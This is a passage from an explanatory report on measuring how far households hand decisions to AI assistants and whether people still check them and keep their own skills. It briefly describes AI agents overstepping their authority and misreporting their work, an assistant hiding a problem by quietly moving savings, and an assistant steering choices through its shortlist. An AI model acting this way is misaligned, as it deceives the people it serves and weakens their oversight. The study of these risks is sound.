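Shopping surveys find a similar reluctance to let AI act, but the degree varies with the wording of the question. In a January 2026 survey commissioned by the email marketing company Omnisend, 8 percent of the 1,072 US shoppers surveyed were "fully comfortable" with AI completing purchases, and nearly three-quarters wanted some restriction, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control*. In a survey by the advertising agency Horizon Media, covered by the trade magazine Chain Store Age, 33 percent were comfortable with AI completing a purchase and 70 percent with AI hunting for deals. The research firm Exploding Topics surveyed 1,009 US consumers for Search Engine Land's *New data* and found that 77 percent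 had used AI to help them shop in the past six months, but nearly a third would not let it spend anything.

Between 8 percent and two-thirds of shoppers say they would be comfortable letting AI buy things for them, depending on the question. They may behave differently once a shop offers the option at checkout. Payment records would be better evidence if they showed whether the shopper had approved each item, the whole basket or only a monthly budget.

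### What users of coding agents do

Records from programming show what people actually let an AI do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval and let it act alone. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 did it in over 40 percent.

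Interruptions also became more common with experience. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9 percent. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic attributes the increase to experienced users no longer approving every step, and instead watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this explanation some support.

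Other explanations are possible. An auto-approved turn can run longer, which leaves more time for an interruption, so interruptions per turn could rise even if people paid less attention per minute. The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day.

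Anthropic also looked at software that other companies built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones. This is the opposite of the pattern in the example household, which leaves decisions about milk to AI but makes those about its benefit claim itself. However, complex tasks are not always the important ones.

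Household use differs from programming, and Anthropic cautions that its findings may not hold outside software. A programmer can run code to see whether it works and can usually restore the previous version, but a parent can't test a benefit claim before sending it and may learn of a mistake from a letter weeks later. Many programmers also sit at the screen while the agent works, whereas a household assistant might place an order overnight, when nobody is there to interrupt.

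Companies can also change the delegation rate by changing default settings, without any user making a choice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August an automated check would replace the user's approval of each action by default, and that most Claude apps would follow in late October. Anyone tracking a household's rate over time therefore needs to record these changes, or a software update could look like a change in the family's behaviour.

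### When asking becomes delegating

Even a perfect record of whether a person or an AI took the final step in each decision would miss people who took it themselves because a chatbot told them to. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation by how people think about a decision. In its strong sense, people delegate when they adopt an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation of their own. By this definition, a parent who asks a chatbot which school is best has delegated the choice if they enrol the child that afternoon, but not if they visit three schools first.

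One review argues that existing studies do not establish that people widely delegate decisions to AI. Most of the research it covers, on health, law, finance and personal support, measures what people intend to do, would be willing to do, or report using. Very little of it observes people relying on AI in a decision with consequences. Earlier work on automation also gives no reason to assume that they will, since people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes reject them after a single error. The Pew and Census Bureau surveys also do not observe people relying on AI in such decisions.

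To find out when people go from asking AI for advice to delegating decisions to it, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest measuring how often people follow an AI recommendation that conflicts with their earlier view, with expert advice or with an alternative shown to them by researchers. They also suggest tracking whether people search less, spend less time weighing options, seek fewer second opinions or become less willing to justify a decision in their own words. They predict that repeated exposure to confident AI advice will reduce independent searching in some areas of life, and say that stable or increased deliberation would be evidence against this prediction.

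Blank and colleagues found that visits to search sites fell among households that adopted ChatGPT, which fits this prediction but doesn't confirm it. Those households may have searched less because ChatGPT had already shown them several alternatives. A fair test also needs a human baseline, since many people follow the advice of a doctor or a knowledgeable relative without checking it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who can't afford a professional.

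### Who decides the weekly shop

Families also make many decisions together, and an assistant can change how they do it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Moon and Boudreaux, who work at the US research institute RAND, built the model with government, the economy and society in mind, but it can be tried on a family decision such as a grocery order.

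A decisive coalition is a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who or what belongs to them.

Suppose the two parents and the grandmother vote on each disputed item in the weekly order, and the majority wins. Any two of them can settle the matter, so there are three minimal coalitions, each made up of two people. The model describes three ways in which AI could erode this arrangement:

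- **Disenfranchisement:** People drop out of the decision. If the order moves to an app that the grandmother can't use, only the parents are left, and they have to agree. One minimal coalition remains.
- **AI enfranchisement:** The AI gains a say. If the assistant takes over the grandmother's vote, there are still three minimal coalitions of two, but two of them now include the assistant. Either parent can outvote the other with its support.
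- **Agenda control:** Everyone keeps their vote, but the assistant selects the options.

Agenda control is the least visible of these. Suppose the three adults rank Friday's dinner like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent | Curry | Pasta | Fish |
| The other parent | Pasta | Fish | Curry |
| The grandmother | Fish | Curry | Pasta |

If the assistant offers curry and pasta, curry wins by two votes to one. If it offers pasta and fish, pasta wins, and if it offers fish and curry, fish wins. With the three adults' rankings, an assistant can produce any of the three dinners by leaving out the right dish, even though the adults vote freely and the result always has majority support.

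The delegation rate in this example is zero because people made every final choice. The minimal coalitions among the voters haven't changed either. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people never learn about the options the AI excluded. Shoppers also seem to accept this kind of help readily. In a Horizon Media survey, 70 percent were comfortable with AI deal-hunting, but only 27 percent believed that AI shopping agents work for consumers.

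Researchers could test for agenda control directly. Boudreaux says he sets out his own ideas before asking an AI anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. A study could similarly ask a parent to write down five dinners before opening the app, then record how many of them the assistant suggests. In randomly chosen weeks, researchers could also add back an option the assistant had left out. If families often picked it, the shortlist had been leaving out options they wanted. The fair comparison is with how the family shopped before, since supermarkets also decide what to stock and what to put at eye level.

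In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A household where one parent decides everything fits that description without any AI, so who belongs to the coalition matters as much as how many coalitions there are. It can also be hard to tell which coalitions are decisive in practice. If either parent can cancel the grocery order, the assistant is not formally decisive. But if nobody has opened a confirmation email for a year, the assistant may be decisive in practice, and the family would find out only if they wanted something different and tried to get it.

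Boudreaux also suggests tracking the scope of an AI's authority, meaning whether it handles one task or many. A household could do this by counting the kinds of decision that the assistant's settings let it make without approval. This would not require weighting the decisions or listing every one. The count would rise if, for example, the parents had let the assistant act alone only on groceries and then added benefit claims.

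### Helpful and harmful delegation

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that many proposed measures don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, many people would see that as good, and the coders would not necessarily have lost any power that matters.

The objection correctly applies to adoption figures, and also to the delegation rate, even when the rate is weighted. If an assistant handles two families' disability claims, they could have the same weighted rate even though one family had never managed to finish the form and the other used to win appeals on its own.

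Adoption figures can still set an upper limit on how many people knowingly hand a decision to AI. If 8 percent of adults ask chatbots about an election, no more than about 8 percent can be knowingly letting one decide their vote. The limit does not cover influence that people don't notice, such as an AI summary at the top of a search page. Researchers can use the weighted rate to find the decisions where a mistake would harm a family most, and study those more closely.

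The post suggests interviews for this closer look, and proposes that people are more disempowered when they are less able to predict how a system will behave. Researchers could ask a parent what will be in Thursday's order, or what the assistant would do if the electricity price rose by a tenth, and compare the answers with what happens. A parent may correctly predict that the assistant will choose a brand the family dislikes, so the interviewer should also ask whether the parent would have made the same choice, and how the assistant came to be making it. A high weighted rate is much more worrying if the parents can't say when the assistant took over the benefit claim, or what it would do with a letter from the benefits office, than if they can explain that they handed the claim over after two failed attempts.

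## Whether people still check and overrule the AI

A household can hand over many decisions and still control them, as long as someone checks the assistant's work and corrects its mistakes. The delegation rate doesn't measure whether anyone does this. For example, a parent who taps "send" on the grandmother's benefit claim may have missed a wrong date in it.

Engineers and psychologists have studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits for decades, and they distinguish two failures. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works, as when a parent doesn't open a claim the assistant prepared because the last ten forms were fine. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation over other evidence, even when the recommendation is wrong. For example, a parent might open the claim, see that the date differs from the one on the hospital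 letter, and assume the assistant is right.

### Why people are poor monitors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators to watch for faults, a task Bainbridge considered close to impossible. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring well once a machine has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as a parent can tap "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

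Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A parent is in the same position when an assistant picks one electricity tariff out of sixty. They would spot an absurd choice, but to find out whether it was the best one, they would have to redo the comparison the assistant was supposed to save them.

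*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how automation affects people's attention. In four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the percentage switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one.

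The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then caught failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other things to do, which is when a family most wants an assistant. A parent tested in a quiet room with one form to read will look more vigilant than the same parent while cooking dinner. The constant group also included people whose routine was consistently poor, so constant reliability itself seems to dull attention, even when it is low.

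A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as missing a deadline because the system gave no reminder, and errors of commission, such as acting on wrong advice. It affects teams as well as individuals, and according to the review, neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If this carries over to homes, asking both parents to approve the claim is less of a safeguard than it sounds, and a warning under every draft that AI makes mistakes will do little to prevent these errors.

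### Why a better assistant's mistakes can be harder to catch

A more reliable assistant makes fewer mistakes, but its user may catch a smaller share of them. One reason is that after reading fifty correct grocery orders, a person comes to see checking them as a waste of time.

The mistakes may also change. Suppose an assistant makes ten mistakes a month, five absurd (forty kilos of onions) and five plausible (the wrong size of nappies). A parent catches only the absurd ones, which are half the total. Then an upgrade fixes all the absurd mistakes and three of the plausible ones. The parent now catches neither of the remaining two, despite reading as carefully as before.

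Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. An assistant that covered a rising electricity bill by moving money out of savings would camouflage the problem. No payment would bounce, so the parents might not find out until the savings ran out.

Users of current AI agents seem to see the same difficulty. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts, many from coding forums, to list 23 ways agents depart from what their users expect, such as overstepping their authority or misreporting what they did. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. Those the users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

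These ratings are users' opinions about how easy the failures are to notice, and nobody tested whether the users would have caught them. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who merely found it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but people who missed a failure would not know they had experienced it, so those who reported experience are partly selected for having noticed.

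### What a falling override rate can mean

The override rate is the easiest measure of checking to collect, because the assistant's log already records which suggestions the user rejected, changed or reversed. But it is easy to misread. In the table, an assistant makes 100 suggestions and the user never rejects a good one.

| | Wrong suggestions | Wrong ones caught | Override rate | Share of wrong ones caught | Mistakes that get through |
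|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an upgrade | 10 | 5 | 5% | 50% | 5 |
| After the upgrade | 2 | 1 | 1% | 50% | 1 |
| No upgrade, but the user stops paying attention | 10 | 1 | 1% | 10% | 9 |

After the upgrade, the user is just as vigilant as before, but overrides fall from 5 percent to 1 percent and fewer mistakes get through. The inattentive user in the last row has the same 1 percent override rate but lets nine mistakes through. A falling override rate could therefore mean that the product has improved or that people have stopped checking it.

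A rising override rate is also hard to interpret. A parent who swaps one pasta for another may have changed their mind about dinner, and one who has lost patience with the assistant may reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

Two other rates are needed. The rejection rate for wrong advice, *r*, is the share of wrong suggestions that the user rejects. The acceptance rate for right advice, *a*, is the share of right suggestions that the user accepts. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the override rate is *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). Before the upgrade, that is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0, or 5 percent. Because the override rate depends on *p*, *r* and *a*, it isn't enough on its own to work out all three.

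Neither rate is enough alone, because a user can get a perfect *r* by rejecting everything or a perfect *a* by accepting everything. Adding the two rates and subtracting 100 percent gives a simple measure of how well the user can tell good advice from bad. It is zero for both of those users and for anyone who rejects suggestions at random, and 100 percent for a user who never makes a mistake.

### Planting mistakes on purpose

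In a seeded-error test, researchers put mistakes into the AI's suggestions, so they know which ones are wrong, which an ordinary log doesn't record. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes this kind of test to reveal when people are "rubber-stamping" an AI's decisions.

To run the test at home, researchers could first get the adults to agree that some of the assistant's drafts over the coming months will contain deliberate mistakes. They then alter a few drafts, adding a wrong date, a duplicate subscription or a tariff with an exit fee, and verify that a comparison set is correct. They record whether anyone rejects, corrects or queries each draft. A hold on outgoing messages and payments stops uncaught planted mistakes from leaving the house. Researchers estimate *r* from the altered drafts and *a* from the verified ones. They can plant mistakes of the same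 kinds and difficulty every year, so a change in the result is less likely to come from a change in the assistant's own mistakes.

One household provides very few data points. If a family catches 10 of 20 planted mistakes, the 95 percent range for its true catch rate runs from roughly 30 to 70 percent, and planting those 20 mistakes at one a week takes about five months. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 50 to 25 percent, researchers would need nearly 60 planted mistakes before the change and as many after it. The test could detect declining vigilance across 200 households with a few mistakes each, but it can't show much about one particular family within a year.

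Planting more mistakes would speed up the study but also change the behaviour being studied. If an assistant gets 2 actions in 100 wrong and researchers add 5 more mistakes, it will seem to be wrong more than three times as often as it is. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. In the flight simulation, people watched better when reliability varied, so a burst of planted mistakes could also raise the vigilance that researchers are trying to measure.

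The test also has ethical limits. If the hold failed, the grandmother could lose her award because of a wrong date in a real claim, and she may not be the person who agreed to the test. Nobody should plant mistakes in medicine doses or allergy information. Practice claims would remove the danger, but people may read them differently when they know the claims aren't real.

An audit can show whether a family catches the assistant's mistakes without deceiving anyone. A reviewer goes through the assistant's past actions with the family, identifies the real mistakes, and finds out which ones someone caught at the time. But if 2 percent of the actions are wrong, the reviewer would have to go through about 1,000 to find 20 mistakes.

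A commenter on the forum post objects that planted mistakes tend to be the kind researchers already expect, and that the test ignores incentives that stop people from correcting the mistakes they notice. For example, a parent may notice an unwanted subscription but keep it because cancelling means forty minutes on the phone. Researchers should therefore count noticing and correcting separately.

### The cognitive surrender experiments

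Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran what amounts to a seeded-error test with 1,372 people. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

A chatbot appeared next to each puzzle, and participants could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

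In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when its answer was right and 31.5 percent right when its answer was wrong. They opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and those who opened it followed wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time.

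*Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the news site The Next Web, repeats that last number, reporting that people accepted wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time, but omits that it covers only the puzzles where people asked the chatbot. Across all puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, including those where people didn't ask, the figure is about 42 percent.

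Even for people who opened the chat, 80 percent overstates the harm, because many of them would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. If they would otherwise have done as well as the people working alone, they would have got about 46 in 100 right. Judging by the published figures, they got around 19 right. By this rough estimate, wrong advice made them miss a correct answer in about 27 cases out of 100. The true number may be lower, since people who enjoy effortful thinking used the chat less, and those who opened it may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

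In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table covers only the puzzles for which people opened the chat.

| | Rejected wrong advice (*r*) | Accepted right advice (*a*) | *r* + *a* − 100 |
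|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 92.7% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 80.3% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30-second limit | 27.7% | 67.4% | −4.9 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 87.6% | 7.6 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 92.2% | 34.5 |

Under the time limit, people showed no sign of telling right advice from wrong. The negative score shouldn't be taken literally, because the difference between the timed and untimed groups was not statistically significant and some of the apparent rejections may have come from people who ran out of time.

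With payment and feedback, people rejected more than twice as much wrong advice and accepted slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at judging it, not just more suspicious. This is hard to square with the 2010 review's conclusion about training and instructions, although reducing a bias is easier than preventing it. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so either could account for most of the effect. Households tend to lack the feedback. A benefit claim can matter a great deal to a family, but they may never learn which line of the form caused a problem.

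Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. In the first experiment, average confidence was 65 percent without the chatbot and 77 percent with it, while average accuracy rose only from about 46 to 51 percent. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Asking parents how sure they are that the bills are right is therefore no substitute for testing the parents.

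The experiments show convincingly that people adopt wrong answers from an AI. They are weaker evidence of surrender, because Shaw and Nave infer it from the answers people gave. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it persuasive counts the same as someone who copied the number. Everyday use also differs from a single session of trick puzzles. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a bigger limitation is that it was scripted to be wrong half the time, and no family would keep an assistant like that. People might check an assistant even less if it were wrong only once in a hundred times.

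### Bills that nobody opens

Automatic payment removed a routine check from many homes long before AI assistants did. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, argues that people who no longer need to look at their bills lose track of the price and use more. The data included more than 14 million monthly household records from 1994 to 2010 from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina. Sexton compared customers' electricity use before and after they enrolled in automatic payment with the use of customers who did not enrol.

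Households enrolled in automatic bill payment used 4 to 6 percent more electricity, and commercial customers used 8 percent more, according to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015). "Budget billing" spreads the cost of peak seasons evenly over the year, so bills still arrive but no longer rise in expensive months. Low-income households that joined it used 7 percent more electricity.

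*The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation* (Lott, 2017) similarly found that households in Reno, Nevada, used 2 to 3 percent more water after enrolling in automatic payment and 1 percent more after switching to paperless bills. The increase from automatic payment did not differ significantly between cheaper and more expensive homes, which Lott takes as evidence that inattention rather than rising income caused it.

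Neither study assigned automatic payment at random. A family might enrol in the month a baby arrives, and extra laundry would then explain the increase in electricity use. The utilities also did not record who read their bills, so inattention is inferred from meter readings. Still, two utilities selling different things in different states saw increases of a similar kind, and the size is believable.

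In these studies, when a system stops requiring people to look at their bills, many seem to look less, and their behaviour changes in ways they may not have chosen. The studies don't show that people then miss mistakes, because the bills were presumably correct. The method also suits household monitoring because it uses existing records, covers the same home for years and doesn't require anyone to plant a mistake. Researchers could compare families' electricity use, duplicate subscriptions and bank fees before and after they let an assistant handle their bills.

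Sexton suggested one-click payment, in which customers would have to open an email, text message or web page at least once a month before the money left their account. This would show people the price again and take them little time. But a monthly click could become as automatic as the log entries made by Bainbridge's operators. People may also want to drop the step, as experienced users of coding agents increasingly turn approvals off. A better prompt might ask a question that people can't answer without looking at the bill, such as whether it went up or down.

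Smart thermostats can log each time someone changes the temperature by hand, but these logs need careful interpretation. People can feel that a room is cold without being vigilant about the heating schedule, so frequent overrides are little evidence of whether the same family would spot a wrong date on a form. Some overrides are also mistakes, as when somebody turns the dial to 26 degrees hoping to warm the room faster. Others are aimed at another person in the house who chose the setting. To learn anything about control, researchers would have to ask who made each change and why, and whether everyone at home knows how to make one.

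### When it makes sense not to check

Nobody checks everything, and anyone who tried would gain little from an assistant. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the work. The argument for selective checking is that attention is limited, so people should focus on where mistakes are likely or serious.

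Checking an action is worthwhile on average if *psL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *s* is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* is the loss if it goes through, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose 2 percent of the assistant's actions are wrong, a check catches half of the mistakes, and the parent values time at $15 an hour. Spending ten seconds to check a grocery item isn't worthwhile if a wrong item wastes $3, because the check costs about 4 cents and saves an average of 3 cents. Spending twenty minutes to check a benefit claim is worthwhile if a mistake would cost $2,000, because the check costs $5 and saves an average of $20.

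By this calculation, the parent should stop reading claims if an upgrade cuts the error rate to 0.4 percent, because reading one would then save an average of only $4 and take $5 of time. The family would still be better off on average than before the upgrade. An unread claim would have an expected loss of $8, compared with $25 for a claim the parent read before the upgrade ($5 in time and $20 in missed mistakes). But these are averages over many claims, and the family sends in only one. If it can't absorb a loss of $2,000, it has good reason to spend $5 of time lowering that risk.

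The puzzle experiments partly support this argument. Relying on a chatbot that was wrong half the time could be reasonable in the first experiment, because people working alone were wrong more often than that, and those with the chatbot did slightly better on average. Money and feedback also increased checking, as the argument predicts. Yet people who had both still followed 58 percent of the wrong advice they saw. Their average accuracy was 63.3 percent with the chatbot available and 64.2 percent on a puzzle they did without it, so they were no longer benefiting from it overall.

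Lott's drought results suggest that many people don't check again when circumstances change, as they would if they were choosing well when to check. When the Reno utility asked for voluntary cuts, customers on automatic payment used an additional 6 percent more water than other customers. They may have missed both the bill and the appeal. Or people who care less about saving water may be more likely to automate their payments. Since most of the benefit of saving water goes to others, ignoring the appeal needn't have been a mistake from the household's own point of view.

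The argument also assumes that people know *p* and *L* before they check. A family rarely knows how often its assistant is wrong, because the family can't count the mistakes it misses. The stakes can be just as hard to see, as with the date on the claim. If the users Mittal and colleagues questioned are right, the worst failures are among the hardest to notice.

In seeded-error tests, researchers could distinguish selective checking from complacency by planting mistakes with different stakes. A family that catches 10 percent of the wrong groceries and 90 percent of the wrong dates is directing its attention sensibly, so its low overall score is not a concern. A family that catches only 10 percent of both is missing mistakes that matter. The researchers should then show the parents a claim they wrongly accepted, tell them it contains a mistake, and ask them to find it. Parents who find the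 mistake within a minute had stopped looking, whereas those who still can't find it may have lost the necessary skill or never had it, and reading more carefully won't help them.

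## Whether people can still do the task without AI

A withdrawal test takes away the AI that people normally use and measures how well they do the task without it. To tell whether parents have lost the skill of reading a benefit claim or never had it, researchers also need an unaided score from before the household started using the assistant, and hardly any household has one.

### Lost, never learned or no longer trusted

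A parent who used to read benefits letters well and now reads them badly has lost a skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for this kind of loss. It describes deskilling as the most visible kind of harm, because doctors' earlier assessments show that they were once competent. Parents have no such assessments of how well they read letters.

A ten-year-old who always lets the assistant plan bus journeys may never learn to read a timetable. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the child with children of the same age who plan their own journeys.

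People can also lose confidence in a skill they still have. *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* describes the McGill GPS questionnaire, which has one scale for how often people use satellite navigation and another for whether they feel anxious or get lost without it. A driver who feels anxious without GPS but still finds the way has mainly lost confidence, and a few successful trips without it might restore that confidence.

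People can also be overconfident after using AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a round of a board game with an AI's help and 100 played without it. Those with help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the others. In later rounds without the AI, they had no reliable advantage but still rated their own success more highly than the others did. The players who did best with the AI's help tended to do worse in those later rounds.

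### How to compute skill retention

Skill retention is a person's unaided score after a period of AI use divided by their unaided score before it. Researchers compare this ratio with the same ratio for people who did not use AI. In an invented example, 200 parents look for errors in a set of bills and official letters, and half of them then use an assistant for a year.

| | Errors found unaided, before | Errors found with the assistant | Errors found unaided, after | Skill retention |
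|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents with an assistant | 60% | 90% | 48% | 0.80 |
| Parents without one | 60% | – | 57% | 0.95 |

Measuring only the work parents did with the assistant would show an improvement of half, but on their own they now find a fifth fewer errors than before. The assistant does not explain the whole fall, because the other parents also found 5 percent fewer errors, perhaps because the second set of letters was harder. After adjusting for that decline (0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84), the parents with an assistant ended up about 16 percent below where they would otherwise have been.

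Skill retention of 1 does not rule out a problem. If the parents without an assistant had improved to 66 percent through practice, those with one who stayed at 60 percent would have missed that improvement. The ratio is also useless for beginners, because dividing by a starting score near zero can give almost any answer. Most studies of learners therefore compare the final unaided scores of two groups. They often express the gap in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person.

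*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study of logic puzzles in which people who had asked an AI for help solved 3.42 items a minute once it was gone, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. On average, the AI users had solved 0.22 more items a minute with help than they later did without it. But people chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often.

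### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Experienced doctors are good subjects for studying skill loss because they clearly had the skill to begin with. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided procedures, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. That is a skill retention of 0.79, but the study had no comparison group.

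The review notes that the season or the mix of patients could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

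Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance on AI. Three months seems a short time for an expert to forget what an adenoma looks like, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen and searched less widely when it was off.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

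| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while the software was on. Their unaided rate afterward did not differ significantly from their initial unaided rate, particularly after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

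Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing from the software, may also never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived, though doctors may have been improving with time anyway.

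The difference in timing matters for household tests too. A family whose assistant fails for a day is like the Polish doctors, who were still used to having help. If the family cancelled its assistant months ago, it has had time to readjust and is more like the Norwegian doctors. Researchers should test both situations, because a family that copes well after a month without the assistant may still miss a deadline on the first day.

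### When AI gets in the way of learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes practised maths in four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had one that gave hints but not answers, and some had no AI.

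KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports a trial in which students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17 percent lower on a test taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had worked alone. The trial covered one school and a few topics. It shows that students with the ordinary chatbot learned less new material, but not that they forgot maths they already knew.

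Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they supervise an AI. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

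Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who only asked it for code averaged 39 percent, while two who asked for code and then questioned the assistant about it averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the more curious programmers might have learned more under any conditions. The quiz also came immediately afterwards and did not ask anyone to write code, so it measured understanding rather than the ability to do the whole job alone.

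In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what happens when people lose access to AI. They recruited 1,222 US adults online for three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension. People in the AI groups had a chatbot in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems.

| | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by people who never had it |
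|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The second fractions experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak solvers in the AI group could pass this check by copying the chatbot's answers. The second screened people with a pretest they took without AI instead, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

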